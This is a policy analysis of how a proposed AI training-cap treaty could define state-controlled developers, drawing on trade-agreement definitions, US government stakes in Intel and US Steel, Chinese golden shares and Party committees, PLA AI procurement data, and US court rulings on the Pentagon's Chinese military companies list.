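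### Counting shares, votes and board seats

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, avoids the term "public body". It took over its chapter on state-owned enterprises from an earlier agreement, the TPP, with no substantial change, as Matsushita and Lim, in *Taming Leviathan as Merchant*, note. The chapter's text is in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*. The United States, Mexico and Canada adopted a somewhat wider definition in their own agreement, the USMCA, whose text is in the International Trade Administration's *State-Owned Enterprises and Designated Monopolies* (2023). Under both agreements, an enterprise must be "principally engaged in commercial activities" and meet at least one of these criteria:

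| Criterion | CPTPP, Article 17.1 | USMCA, Article 22.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | The state directly owns more than 50% | The state directly or indirectly owns more than 50% |
| Votes | The state controls more than 50% through ownership interests | The same, through direct or indirect interests |
| Board | The state can appoint a majority | The same |
| Minority stake | No separate criterion | The stake gives the state power to control the enterprise |

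David Gantz, a trade lawyer at Rice University's Baker Institute, prefers such "bright-line rules" to the vague WTO term, according to Rice University's *Watch for trade deal's impact on state-owned businesses, says Baker Institute expert*. The first three USMCA criteria are numerical and fit that description, but the fourth is a functional test. It says a government has the power to control an enterprise if its stake lets it "determine or direct important matters", such as major investments or a merger. Ordinary protections for minority shareholders do not count, and the decision depends on all the relevant facts. The EU-Mercosur agreement includes a similar test. In the Brazilian government's copy of the text, the definition covers majority shares, majority votes or "an equivalent degree of control".

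Both Pacific and North American rules make a government's stake in a company fairly easy to check. Governments must publish or exchange lists of their state-owned enterprises and update them every year. If another party asks about an enterprise and explains how trade might suffer, the government must disclose its percentage of shares and votes, any special rights attached to its shares, and the titles of any officials on the board. A training agreement could copy these duties almost word for word.

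### Company A and Institute B

Company A is private under the CPTPP because the government's 5% stake is not a majority of the shares and, as far as anyone knows, does not come with a majority of the votes or board seats. The company would also be private under the USMCA if the government's shares were ordinary. If they carried special rights, as some government stakes in technology firms do, its status would be less certain. A right to order a training run would look like control. A right to veto one is harder to classify, since blocking a decision is not quite the same as directing it.

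Company A is almost certainly private under the WTO test as well, because nothing suggests that it has governmental authority. Using a government cluster does not make it part of the state. If the company paid less than the market price for the computing, it would look like a subsidy recipient.

Institute B is harder to classify under the WTO test. Its 70% public funding proves little, but the Appellate Body thought it relevant whether a country's legal order ordinarily treats an entity's functions as governmental. Institute B might therefore qualify as a public body in a country whose law makes building public AI models a task of the state, while an identical institute in another country might not. Turkey had raised this difficulty.

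The CPTPP and USMCA definitions would probably exclude Institute B, even if the government appointed its entire board. Commercial activities must have "an orientation toward profit-making", and a footnote in the USMCA excludes not-for-profit and cost-recovery work. Global Affairs Canada's *State-owned enterprises and designated monopolies chapter summary* gives public transport systems as an example of bodies outside the definition.

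This makes sense in a trade agreement, which is meant to protect competitors from state-backed companies. In an exemption for state developers it would be perverse, because a state-owned company selling a chatbot would be exempt and an army laboratory would not. The CPTPP's main duties also don't apply to enterprises whose commercial revenue was below a threshold in any of the previous three years. The threshold started at 200 million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or more than $250 million, and a young state laboratory could easily earn less.

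Drafters could delete the commercial requirement and the threshold. Institute B has no shares, so it would then qualify if the government could appoint most of its board. The EU-New Zealand agreement treats mixed bodies differently, covering only their commercial activities, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *State-Owned Enterprises*. That approach would not work well for a training run that produces one model for both commercial and public use.

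### Easy to check or hard to avoid

A numerical test is easy to avoid because lawyers can change the numbers without changing much else. To keep a company outside the CPTPP definition, a government could hold exactly 50% of the shares and votes, leave the formal right to appoint most directors with someone else, and still have great influence over the company. The US affiliates rule for export controls also draws a line at 50%. A functional test is harder to avoid because investigators can consider appointments, laws and actual behaviour together, but they need far more information, much of which only the government and the company have.

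Companies usually want to avoid being classed as state-owned enterprises under trade law because the status brings duties. Under the CPTPP, these duties concern both the help that such enterprises receive and the help that they give to others, as Ma (2026) explains in *The Dual-role Doctrine in the CPTPP*. A training exemption would reverse that incentive, so drafters should use the numerical criteria differently. The CPTPP joins the criteria with "or", so a company must fail all of them to escape the status, but a developer seeking an exemption would need to meet only the easiest one. Company A could give the government a special class of shares with most of the votes, or give a ministry the right to appoint most of the board, instead of selling the government another 46% of its shares.

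An exemption should therefore require the state to hold all three: a majority of shares, of votes and of board appointments. It could also require the state to have held these majorities for some time. Singapore's annex to the same chapter offers a partial precedent. Under the annex, some duties on companies owned by Singapore's sovereign wealth funds depend on whether, in the previous five years, the state or a fund appointed the management or most of the board, or directed business decisions. Requiring a similar period of state control before a training run would stop a government from buying a developer just before the run to qualify for the exemption, though it would also exclude a genuine state laboratory founded the year before.

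The functional test is weaker when a government wants a developer to pass it. The Appellate Body said that an express statutory grant of authority could make the decision straightforward, and a willing legislature can pass such a statute. Investigators could still ask whether the developer really performs a governmental function, but they would depend on its home government for the evidence. The CPTPP has a partial remedy here too, since its panels should draw adverse inferences when a party does not cooperate in providing information. Under a similar rule in a training agreement, a government that refused to document its control over a developer would lose the exemption for that developer.

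## Government shareholdings, golden shares and party committees

A government that buys shares in a developer may get a claim on its profits, votes at its shareholder meetings, or special rights that ordinary shareholders lack. These often come together, and the trade-law tests are based mostly on shares and votes, but recent deals have separated them. The US government took nearly a tenth of Intel but promised to vote with the company's board. At US Steel, it can block plant closures but has no right to dividends. In China, a 1% stake in a subsidiary can come with a seat on its board.

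### Money, votes and special rights

The money a government pays for shares in a developer can buy chips and electricity for a larger training run. If the government pays in instalments, it can also use the money to influence the developer, by delaying the next payment when it dislikes the developer's plans. It loses that leverage once it has paid in full. Dividends give the government a reason to care how well a model sells, but no say in how large the model is.

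Shareholders' votes usually affect training decisions only indirectly. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they do not ordinarily vote on individual projects. Managers propose a large training run, and the board may have to approve it. A shareholder with most of the votes can replace a board that refuses to approve it. A shareholder with 5% of the votes needs other shareholders' support, and even 40% of the shares may not be enough if the founders' shares carry extra votes.

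A golden share is a small shareholding, sometimes a single share, that carries special rights such as a veto or a board seat. A veto over training runs above a certain size would give a government more influence over training than 30% of the ordinary votes. But a veto covers only specified decisions, so a government that can block the sale of a factory may have no say over what a developer trains.

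### Intel's shares and Intel's choice

A government that wanted a stake in a frontier AI developer could copy the terms of the United States' deal with the chipmaker Intel. The United States had promised Intel grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and in August 2025 it converted the unpaid grants into an investment. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the government agreed to pay $8.87 billion. About $5.7 billion was grant money paid early, and the rest was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence. In return, the Commerce Department would receive up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company.

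The department was to get 274.6 million of these shares when the grant money arrived. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, to be released as Intel received the Secure Enclave payments. If some of those payments never arrive, the government still gets half of the remaining escrowed shares without paying for them, so it would lose only part of its stake by withholding the money.

The government also received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each within five years. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. Using them all would raise the government's stake in Intel to roughly 15%, at the other shareholders' expense. The warrants therefore discourage Intel from reducing its foundry stake below 51%, without giving the government a formal veto. A government could use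 a similar deal to discourage an AI developer from selling its data centres.

The government's votes give it little independent power. In its press release, Intel described the ownership as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any that the board does not recommend. It may vote freely on some matters, including any proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. A similar exception could matter at an AI developer if shareholders proposed ending the company's military work. It would not let the government order a training run, because shareholders would never vote on one.

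Materials from a shareholder lawsuit suggest that the government pressed Intel to accept its investment, although these terms make it look like a quiet investor in a private company. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's chief executive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others in a Delaware court in March 2026, alleging that Intel's leaders had breached their duties, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel derivative suit tests governance implications of government equity stakes* (2026). *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) quotes board materials from the unsealed case. They record a Commerce Department lawyer's warning to Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and advice that "rejection will have consequences". This account comes from one side of the conversation and is incomplete, because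 the full meeting notes remain sealed at Intel's request.

If the account is right, the government had influence over Intel before it owned any shares, through the grants and the other ways the administration could help or harm the company. The shareholding resulted from that influence, and someone who judged the relationship by the 9.9% stake or the voting clause would have missed most of it.

State ownership can also be a burden abroad. Intel, which earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned investors that a large government stake could subject it to other countries' foreign subsidy laws. A developer that sold shares to its government to gain an exemption would run the same risk. How much that risk deters a developer from selling depends on where its customers are.

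### The US Steel golden share

The American golden share came out of the takeover of US Steel by Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, which agreed in 2023 to pay $14.9 billion. President Biden prohibited the purchase on national security grounds in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it that June on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. According to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), the share that US Steel issued to the government as part of this agreement lets it appoint and remove one independent director. The government can also block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters, transferring production or jobs abroad, cutting the promised investment, buying competing US businesses, and in some cases closing or idling plants. The share carries no dividends and no other votes.

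The power is unusually personal. The Republic's *Trump gets 'golden share' power in US Steel buyout* reports that it belongs to Trump while he is president and will pass to government agencies under his successors. Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, called himself the holder of the share, authorised a senior Commerce Department official to exercise its powers, and appointed one of the department's lawyers as the director. Each man keeps his role only while he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

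The share soon had an effect. In September 2025 US Steel announced it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City, Illinois, plant, which employed about 800 people. It reversed the decision on 19 September. Three days later the White House said it had blocked the plan by threatening to use the golden share, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). US Steel said only that it had "found a solution" and would not discuss the White House's account. The union and a local member of Congress had also applied pressure, so the share may not have been the only reason for the reversal.

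A veto over stopping an activity can work much like an order to continue it. At Granite City, blocking a decision to stop meant that the plant had to keep running. A government with a veto over ending a training run, or over closing the cluster where it takes place, could keep the run going, but it could not make an unwilling developer start one. Drafters who accept special rights as evidence of state control would therefore have to consider each right individually, and the lists of rights may be long and partly secret. Fortune (2025) reported that the companies published a summary of the US Steel terms but not the national security agreement itself.

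### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

By 1 December 2026, the US government held stakes in 41 companies, from small mining firms to Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). The plans for it to take stakes in leading AI developers are proposals, and they differ a good deal in how much control they would give it.

On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, calling the idea "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He did not explain what rights the shares would carry. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public such stakes.

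In July OpenAI reportedly offered a stake of about 5% through a public fund. At the $850 billion valuation that Stan used, the stake would be worth more than $42 billion, but its dollar value has little bearing on control. If the fund held ordinary shares, it would have a large claim on OpenAI's profits and about as much influence over a training run as any other 5% shareholder. OpenAI would be in the same position as Company A, whose government also owns 5%.

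A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock, which a public fund would hold. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people", according to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. His earlier article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, also called for equal representation on company boards.

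The bill would cover companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, according to the summary *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. They would owe the tax 90 days after the law took effect, and any with other businesses would have to separate those businesses from their AI work. One commissioner would have expertise in AI safety, and no more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

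With half the votes and half the board, the commission could normally stop a training run, because a tied vote fails, but it would need support from the other side to start one. Exactly half would be just below the trade-law thresholds, though the USMCA's functional test might still cover the companies. If a training agreement instead set its threshold at "50% or more", a single American law could exempt every large AI developer in the country.

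Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged that Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, although it found support for sharing AI profits across the political spectrum. By early December the administration had turned its attention to the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump had suggested buying a stake but had not raised it with the company, and no size, price or timetable was public, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026). Such a stake might give the government influence over who gets chips, but it would not make Nvidia's customers state developers.

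### One per cent in China

China's golden shares are officially called "special management shares". The Communist Party proposed them in 2013 for important state media companies that were turning into commercial businesses, and the government later extended the idea to private internet platforms. Their origin in media policy helps explain which companies the state chose and what it wanted from them.

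ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, is the best-known case. Reuters reported in August 2021 that a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund backed by China's internet regulator, had bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The stake was not in ByteDance's parent company, which is registered in the Cayman Islands. TikTok has told American legislators that the arrangement concerns licences for news and other content in China and does not affect business elsewhere.

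Alibaba's case is similar. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a fund linked to the same regulator had taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou. Alibaba's Qwen models, among China's best known, originated in its cloud division, where a director of the media subsidiary would have no formal vote on a training run.

A 1% shareholding and one of three board seats are far too small to count as state ownership under either trade agreement's numerical criteria. However, the director still attends meetings, sees the papers and can pass on what the regulator would like. The size of the shareholding does not indicate whether anyone at the company feels free to refuse. It is also hard to decide which company to examine, because a group like ByteDance has many subsidiaries, and the one in which the state holds shares may not be the one that trains the model.

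State investment funds have put far more money into AI start-ups. In March 2025 the model developer Zhipu AI raised more than a billion yuan (about $137 million) from investors that included state-backed funds in Hangzhou, and a state-owned group in Zhuhai invested another 500 million yuan soon afterwards. Local governments make such investments partly to attract promising companies to their cities. Several cities may each own a few per cent of a company without acting together, which complicates a shareholding test. An agreement would have to specify whether to add their stakes up. If the stakes were combined, a company could move into the state category as more cities invested, even if nobody intended that result.

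### Party committees

The Communist Party's presence in companies does not depend on owning shares. Under the Party's constitution, any workplace with three or more full Party members should have a Party organisation. Article 18 of China's Company Law, in force in its present form since July 2024, requires companies to provide the conditions necessary for that organisation's activities.

A Party committee's formal role depends on who owns the company. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party constitution gives the committee a leading role and lets it discuss and decide major issues. Article 170 of the Company Law adds that it studies and discusses important business matters. In a private company, the Party organisation is supposed to guide and supervise compliance with the law, lead the trade union and promote the company's healthy development. These rules do not give it a vote on the budget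 or a veto over projects. The founder may also be the Party secretary, which makes it hard to know whether the Party organisation influences the company or the other way round.

The existence of a Party committee is nearly useless as a test of state control. By the Party's own count, 73% of private and other non-state enterprises had a Party organisation at the end of 2017. An exemption that accepted a committee as proof of state control would cover most sizeable Chinese developers and hardly any developers elsewhere.

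### What studies of company decisions have found

Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng made the best-known argument against relying on ownership in their 2015 article *Beyond Ownership*. They found that large Chinese companies, whoever owned them, were similar in their closeness to the state, their access to subsidies and their role in carrying out government policy. For example, the founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest private companies had belonged to central or local political bodies such as people's congresses. *Beyond Ownership* concluded that ownership is a poor guide to a company's autonomy. However, membership of a people's congress shows only that a company had a connection to the state, not whether the state influenced the company or the company influenced the state.

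Events have partly supported them. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. They did this through regulatory orders, without needing a shareholder vote. As at Intel, the state's most effective tools did not depend on owning shares.

Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Milhaupt later wrote *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, which examined amendments to the charters of Chinese listed companies between 2015 and 2018, when the Party was pressing state-owned enterprises to formalise its role. The state-owned companies varied considerably in how much authority their new clauses gave the Party. A small minority of private companies adopted such clauses without having to, and those with political connections were more likely to do so. This suggests that some clauses were meant to show loyalty and did not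 transfer much power. However, a party committee may have more or less influence than the company's charter provides for.

A field experiment gives better evidence of what businesses expect from a government investor. For *Investing with the Government*, Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked people in China's venture capital and private equity market to rate invented profiles of possible partners, with government ties and other traits varied at random. Respondents had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real partners. On average, fund management firms disliked investors with government ties, though government-owned firms did not. Further evidence pointed to political interference in decisions as the main reason for the dislike.

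These professionals have money at stake, and it would be odd for them to avoid government capital if it came with no influence. But the experiment measured what they wanted to avoid and did not observe officials changing decisions. It also concerned investors in funds, who are a step further from a company than its own shareholders.

Evidence from Brazil suggests that minority stakes can change a company's decisions simply by supplying money. In *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder*, Carlos Inoue, Sergio Lazzarini and Aldo Musacchio studied listed companies in which Brazil's state development bank had bought small holdings. Companies with these holdings tended to earn higher returns on assets, and those short of finance invested more when they had good opportunities. The benefits were much smaller when the company belonged to a larger business group. For an AI developer, the equivalent would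 be a bigger training run that it had already wanted and could now afford. The stake would have influenced the size of the run, but that would hardly make the run the state's.

The two positions on China are easier to reconcile than they seem. Formal ownership is a poor guide to control because the state can also control companies through regulators, licences and the courts. For the same reason, people who see a 1% share or a Party committee as the mechanism of control probably overstate its effect, since a government that can halt a share sale by order does not need a director to object. I don't accept the first position's usual conclusion that every large Chinese company is in effect part of the state. The state's power to interfere does not show that it decided on a particular training run, and none of these studies observed such a decision.

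### What another government could see

Other parties to a training agreement would have to work with whatever leaves a public trace:

| Indicator | What outsiders can usually see | What it reveals about a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of shares | Company registers, investor filings | Who may profit; little about control if the stake is small |
| Votes and voting promises | Filings, if the company is listed | Whether the state could replace the board |
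| Special rights | The company's charter, but perhaps not side agreements | A good deal, if the rights mention training or computers |
| State-appointed directors | Names and often employers | A channel of influence, not its use |
| Party committee | Often its existence, seldom its discussions | Almost nothing |
| Threats and informal requests | Only leaks and lawsuits | Possibly the most, but too late |

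Share percentages and directors' names are the most practical of these. Reuters could report the ByteDance stake because it appeared in Chinese business records, but Chinese data providers have restricted some foreign users' access to company records in recent years. The disclosure duties in the trade agreements already cover special rights. A training agreement would have to extend those duties to side agreements. Otherwise, a party to the agreement could know that a golden share exists without knowing what it allows the government to do.

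Company A remains private on all these indicators. But if the exemption accepted special rights as proof of control, the company could issue its government a single share with a veto over large training runs. The government would not have to buy any dividend-bearing stock, and it could privately promise never to use the veto. Institute B could give a ministry the same veto by changing its statutes.

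## China's military-civil fusion policy and its AI suppliers

China's armed forces buy AI from hundreds of companies, most of which report no state ownership. The US government also lists several of China's largest AI developers as "Chinese military companies", although no state body is known to hold a majority of their shares. Developers could therefore also be classified by their customers and their place in national policy. If supplying an army made a developer part of the state, an exemption for state developers would free much of the Chinese and American AI industries from a cap on training.

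### The policy and its name

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its civilian and defence economies. A predecessor, Deng Xiaoping's 1978 policy, encouraged state-owned weapons makers to also produce civilian goods, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and put more emphasis on bringing civilian companies and technology into defence work.

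In 2017 Xi set up and chaired a Party commission to coordinate the policy, but much of the work stayed with older bodies. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces and oversees their equipment purchases. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities with close ties to the arms industry. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gives companies titles that bring subsidies and tax breaks. Provinces and cities added their own offices, investment funds and industrial parks.

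The policy has four main parts. Through open procurement, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its needs and lets civilian companies bid. Joint research brings universities and arms makers together. Tsinghua University, for example, has cooperation agreements with two state aerospace groups. Shared standards let a factory make one component for both civilian and military markets. Fourth, civilian technology is transferred to military use, and some military technology is transferred to civilian use. None of these parts requires the state to buy shares in the companies or universities involved.

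Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, and Party documents often refer instead to an "integrated national strategic system". McFaul and colleagues find the reasons unclear but think the goals for the defence sector have not changed. American sanctions may have encouraged the change in wording, since the old label can hurt companies abroad. If a treaty relied on the label, Beijing could continue the policy under another name.

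### Who wins the army's AI contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the notices with keywords and a language model, and a person decided cases where the two disagreed. They defined AI broadly to include drones, simulators and data processing as well as language models, but not medical systems.

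The notices listed 1,560 winners. The researchers examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts, and they credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named one. They classed companies that said they were state-owned as state-owned enterprises and the rest as "nontraditional vendors." They put universities and most research institutes in a separate class, but counted an institute run by a state-owned enterprise as part of that enterprise.

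| Class | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The 410 is an estimate from the average value and the share of notices without a price.)

The newer vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about 26% of the disclosed money, while state-owned enterprises took about 63%. The most successful state enterprise, China Electronics Technology Group, bid for 155 contracts and won 90. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, and the Seven Sons together won 114. Only one newer vendor, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20.

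Each of the three classes won between 61% and 63% of the contracts for which the notices list it as a bidder. McFaul and colleagues see this as challenging the idea that state enterprises face little competition. It is weak evidence, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders and omits those who lost badly or never bid.

A "nontraditional" vendor may still have ties to the state. The study puts iFlytek Digital in this class because it reports no state ties. The speech-recognition company iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the ultimate owners afterwards, and iFlytek itself has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker in the same class, has received large investments from two regional governments. One of its founders had been a senior engineer at a state aircraft institute, and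 the company sold the PLA's Rocket Force a complete combat drone, a product that state enterprises had almost always supplied before. The study acknowledges that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Self-reported ownership is a reasonable shortcut for a study of procurement, but a treaty that relied on it would let developers classify themselves.

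The published notices include no classified contracts. Some notices from early 2023 are also missing, and about a quarter of the rest give no price. Companies that do well in public bidding may later win work by private invitation. The unpublished contracts probably favour the state groups, which are still protected from competition for major weapons. The newer vendors' share of all military AI spending is therefore likely to be smaller than their share in the table, though nobody outside the Chinese government can say by how much.

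The sums are tiny by the standards of frontier AI. If a chip performing 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour, the average newer vendor's contract would pay for about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 0.3% of the cap of 10^26 in the running example. At the same price, all the disclosed contracts in the dataset, worth $535.5 million in total, would pay for about one run of the size that Company A is planning. The published record therefore shows the army buying many small products and provides no evidence that it commissions frontier models, although it could do so through classified contracts that would not appear in this data.

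### What the army asks for

A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines the requests that the PLA publishes before it chooses a supplier. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years and concentrates on those for command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

Many of the requests were for software that combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors to find and track targets, especially ships and submarines. Others were for systems that help commanders make decisions, partly because the PLA doubts its own officers' judgement. One request described a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a "fake sample library" for making deepfakes (synthetic video, images and voices), with source material in at least ten languages.

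Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. A supplier could adapt an existing model in that time much more easily than train a frontier model from scratch. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out the youngest companies. Probasco and colleagues contrast this with American and NATO programmes that look for start-ups.

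The requests in the study show what someone in the army wanted, but not whether anyone delivered it or whether it worked. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because they were sensitive, so an inspector from another government could not retrace their work. If an exemption depended on military procurement records, China could remove evidence by taking those records offline.

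### DeepSeek and Alibaba

The evidence that China's frontier developers supply its military is limited. Probasco and colleagues found requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, a private company founded in 2023 that lets anyone download its models' weights (the numbers that training sets). Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders from that year named DeepSeek and one named Alibaba's Qwen. These documents show demand for the models but don't establish that either developer signed a contract, because any software company can download the weights and install them on an army's computers.

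American officials have gone further. In June 2025 one told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and that more than 150 procurement records mentioned it. Reuters could not verify the records. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had helped the PLA with operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the claim, and the newspaper could not independently confirm it. The officials may have had good intelligence, but they did not publish it, so other parties to a treaty would not be able to verify the claims either.

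The PLA's use of a model is a poor test of whether the model's developer is part of the Chinese state. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the PLA had adapted an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence work. Meta said its terms forbade this. The researchers' use of Llama did not make Meta part of the Chinese state, and a Chinese developer that releases downloadable models has just as little control over who uses them.

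### The American definition of a military company

The United States has tried to define the boundary in law. Section 1260H of its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) describes two main grounds for listing a company. The first is that the company is owned by, controlled by, affiliated with or an agent of certain Chinese military, security or other government bodies. The second is that it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry.

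Judge Garcia (2026) explains the second term, "contributor", in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, an appeal by the drone maker DJI. A company can be a contributor if it is "knowingly receiving assistance" from the Chinese government through science and technology programmes that military-industrial planners started. In 2024 Congress widened the definition to include companies affiliated with the commission that supervises state-owned assets, and companies that the Chinese government has named "Single Champions", a title for leading manufacturers in specialised markets.

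The definition's literal wording does not require a company to sell anything to the army. DJI and the Pentagon agreed that a company must also contribute to the defence industry in some way to meet the definition, and the appeal court assumed this without deciding it.

Being on the list used to harm mainly a company's reputation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) that Congress created the list partly to warn others away from the companies. Later laws added penalties. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing procurement contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 a ban will cover many of their products even when someone else sells them. Bills for fiscal 2027 would amend these rules again, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Mapping China in the National Defense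 Authorization Act for FY 2027* (2026).

The Pentagon's list of firms it says aid China's military now extends well beyond arms makers. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon named Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD in February 2026, then withdrew the list within minutes without explanation. It listed all three on 8 June, when it added 65 entities and removed 10, for a total of 188. Tencent, another large AI developer, had been on the list since 2025. According to Herald Corp, the Pentagon cited the companies' direct or indirect ties to the state-assets commission or the industry ministry, and described Alibaba and Baidu as contributors to military-civil fusion.

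Alibaba sued in California later that month, arguing that its listing had "no basis in fact or law" and that it was losing American backers (Tang, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, Associated Press, 2026). A spokesperson denied that Alibaba was a military company or part of any fusion strategy, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). Baidu and BYD also rejected their listings as baseless.

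### What evidence was enough in court

Xiaomi, a smartphone maker, won the first important case in March 2021, under an earlier 1998 law. Under that law, the Pentagon could list a company for being "affiliated with" the PLA or a Chinese ministry, among other grounds. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. A federal judge in Washington took affiliation to mean something close to effective control, found the evidence far too weak and blocked the listing. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list two months later.

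Section 1260H made the government's task easier because assistance from a state programme can now be enough, whereas control was previously necessary. In DJI's case, the Pentagon pointed out that China's economic planning agency had recognised the company as a National Enterprise Technology Centre. A news article said that such centres received subsidies and tax breaks. DJI's lawyers replied that the company had never received any assistance through this title. Garcia held in August 2026 that the Pentagon could reasonably infer from the article that DJI had received assistance. The court required only "substantial evidence", a standard it called "not high".

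The article put the number of such centres at 1,636. DJI said they included Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which the Pentagon had not listed. The court answered that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. That rule is sensible for a regulator with limited staff, but it means the list cannot show which companies fall outside the definition, which an exemption would have to establish.

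DJI won one point on appeal. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and the lower court had relied instead on other evidence in the file. The appeal court sent the question back to the lower court, which may now read the unredacted version. DJI stayed on the list but called the decision "a significant step", according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026).

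Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors that driverless cars use to measure distance. A district court upheld its listing in July 2025, citing the military uses of lidar and the company's cooperation with Chinese agencies, according to EVMagz. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) reversed that judgment four days after the DJI ruling, because the Pentagon had not shown Hesai its unclassified evidence or let it respond before listing it. The ruling left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrects this, and did not decide what "contributor" means.

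The Pentagon argued that advance notice would let companies hide their links to the Chinese government by moving assets into new entities or concealing who owns them. The court found no specific reason to expect this of Hesai, which is publicly traded and already knew it was a target. The general worry is reasonable, but under an exemption developers would want to acquire such links rather than hide them.

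The low standard of proof would also do more harm in an exemption than in a blacklist. A developer exempted on thin evidence would have no reason to go to court, unlike a company that the Pentagon lists on thin evidence. A definition that works tolerably well for a blacklist would therefore be far too generous for an exemption.

### How different is American contracting?

Some specialists think that American officials have exaggerated the policy. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that China had implemented it unevenly and was partly trying to imitate the close relations between the US military and American industry. The CSET studies give them some support. McFaul and colleagues write that the procurement reforms had mixed success and that Chinese policymakers under Hu studied American practice.

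In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Their combined ceiling of $800 million is higher than the disclosed value of all 2,857 Chinese contract notices. The comparison is rough, because the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling and the Chinese figure omits secret work. Anyone who treats a military contract as proof that DeepSeek or Alibaba belongs to the Chinese state would have to say something similar about the leading American developers.

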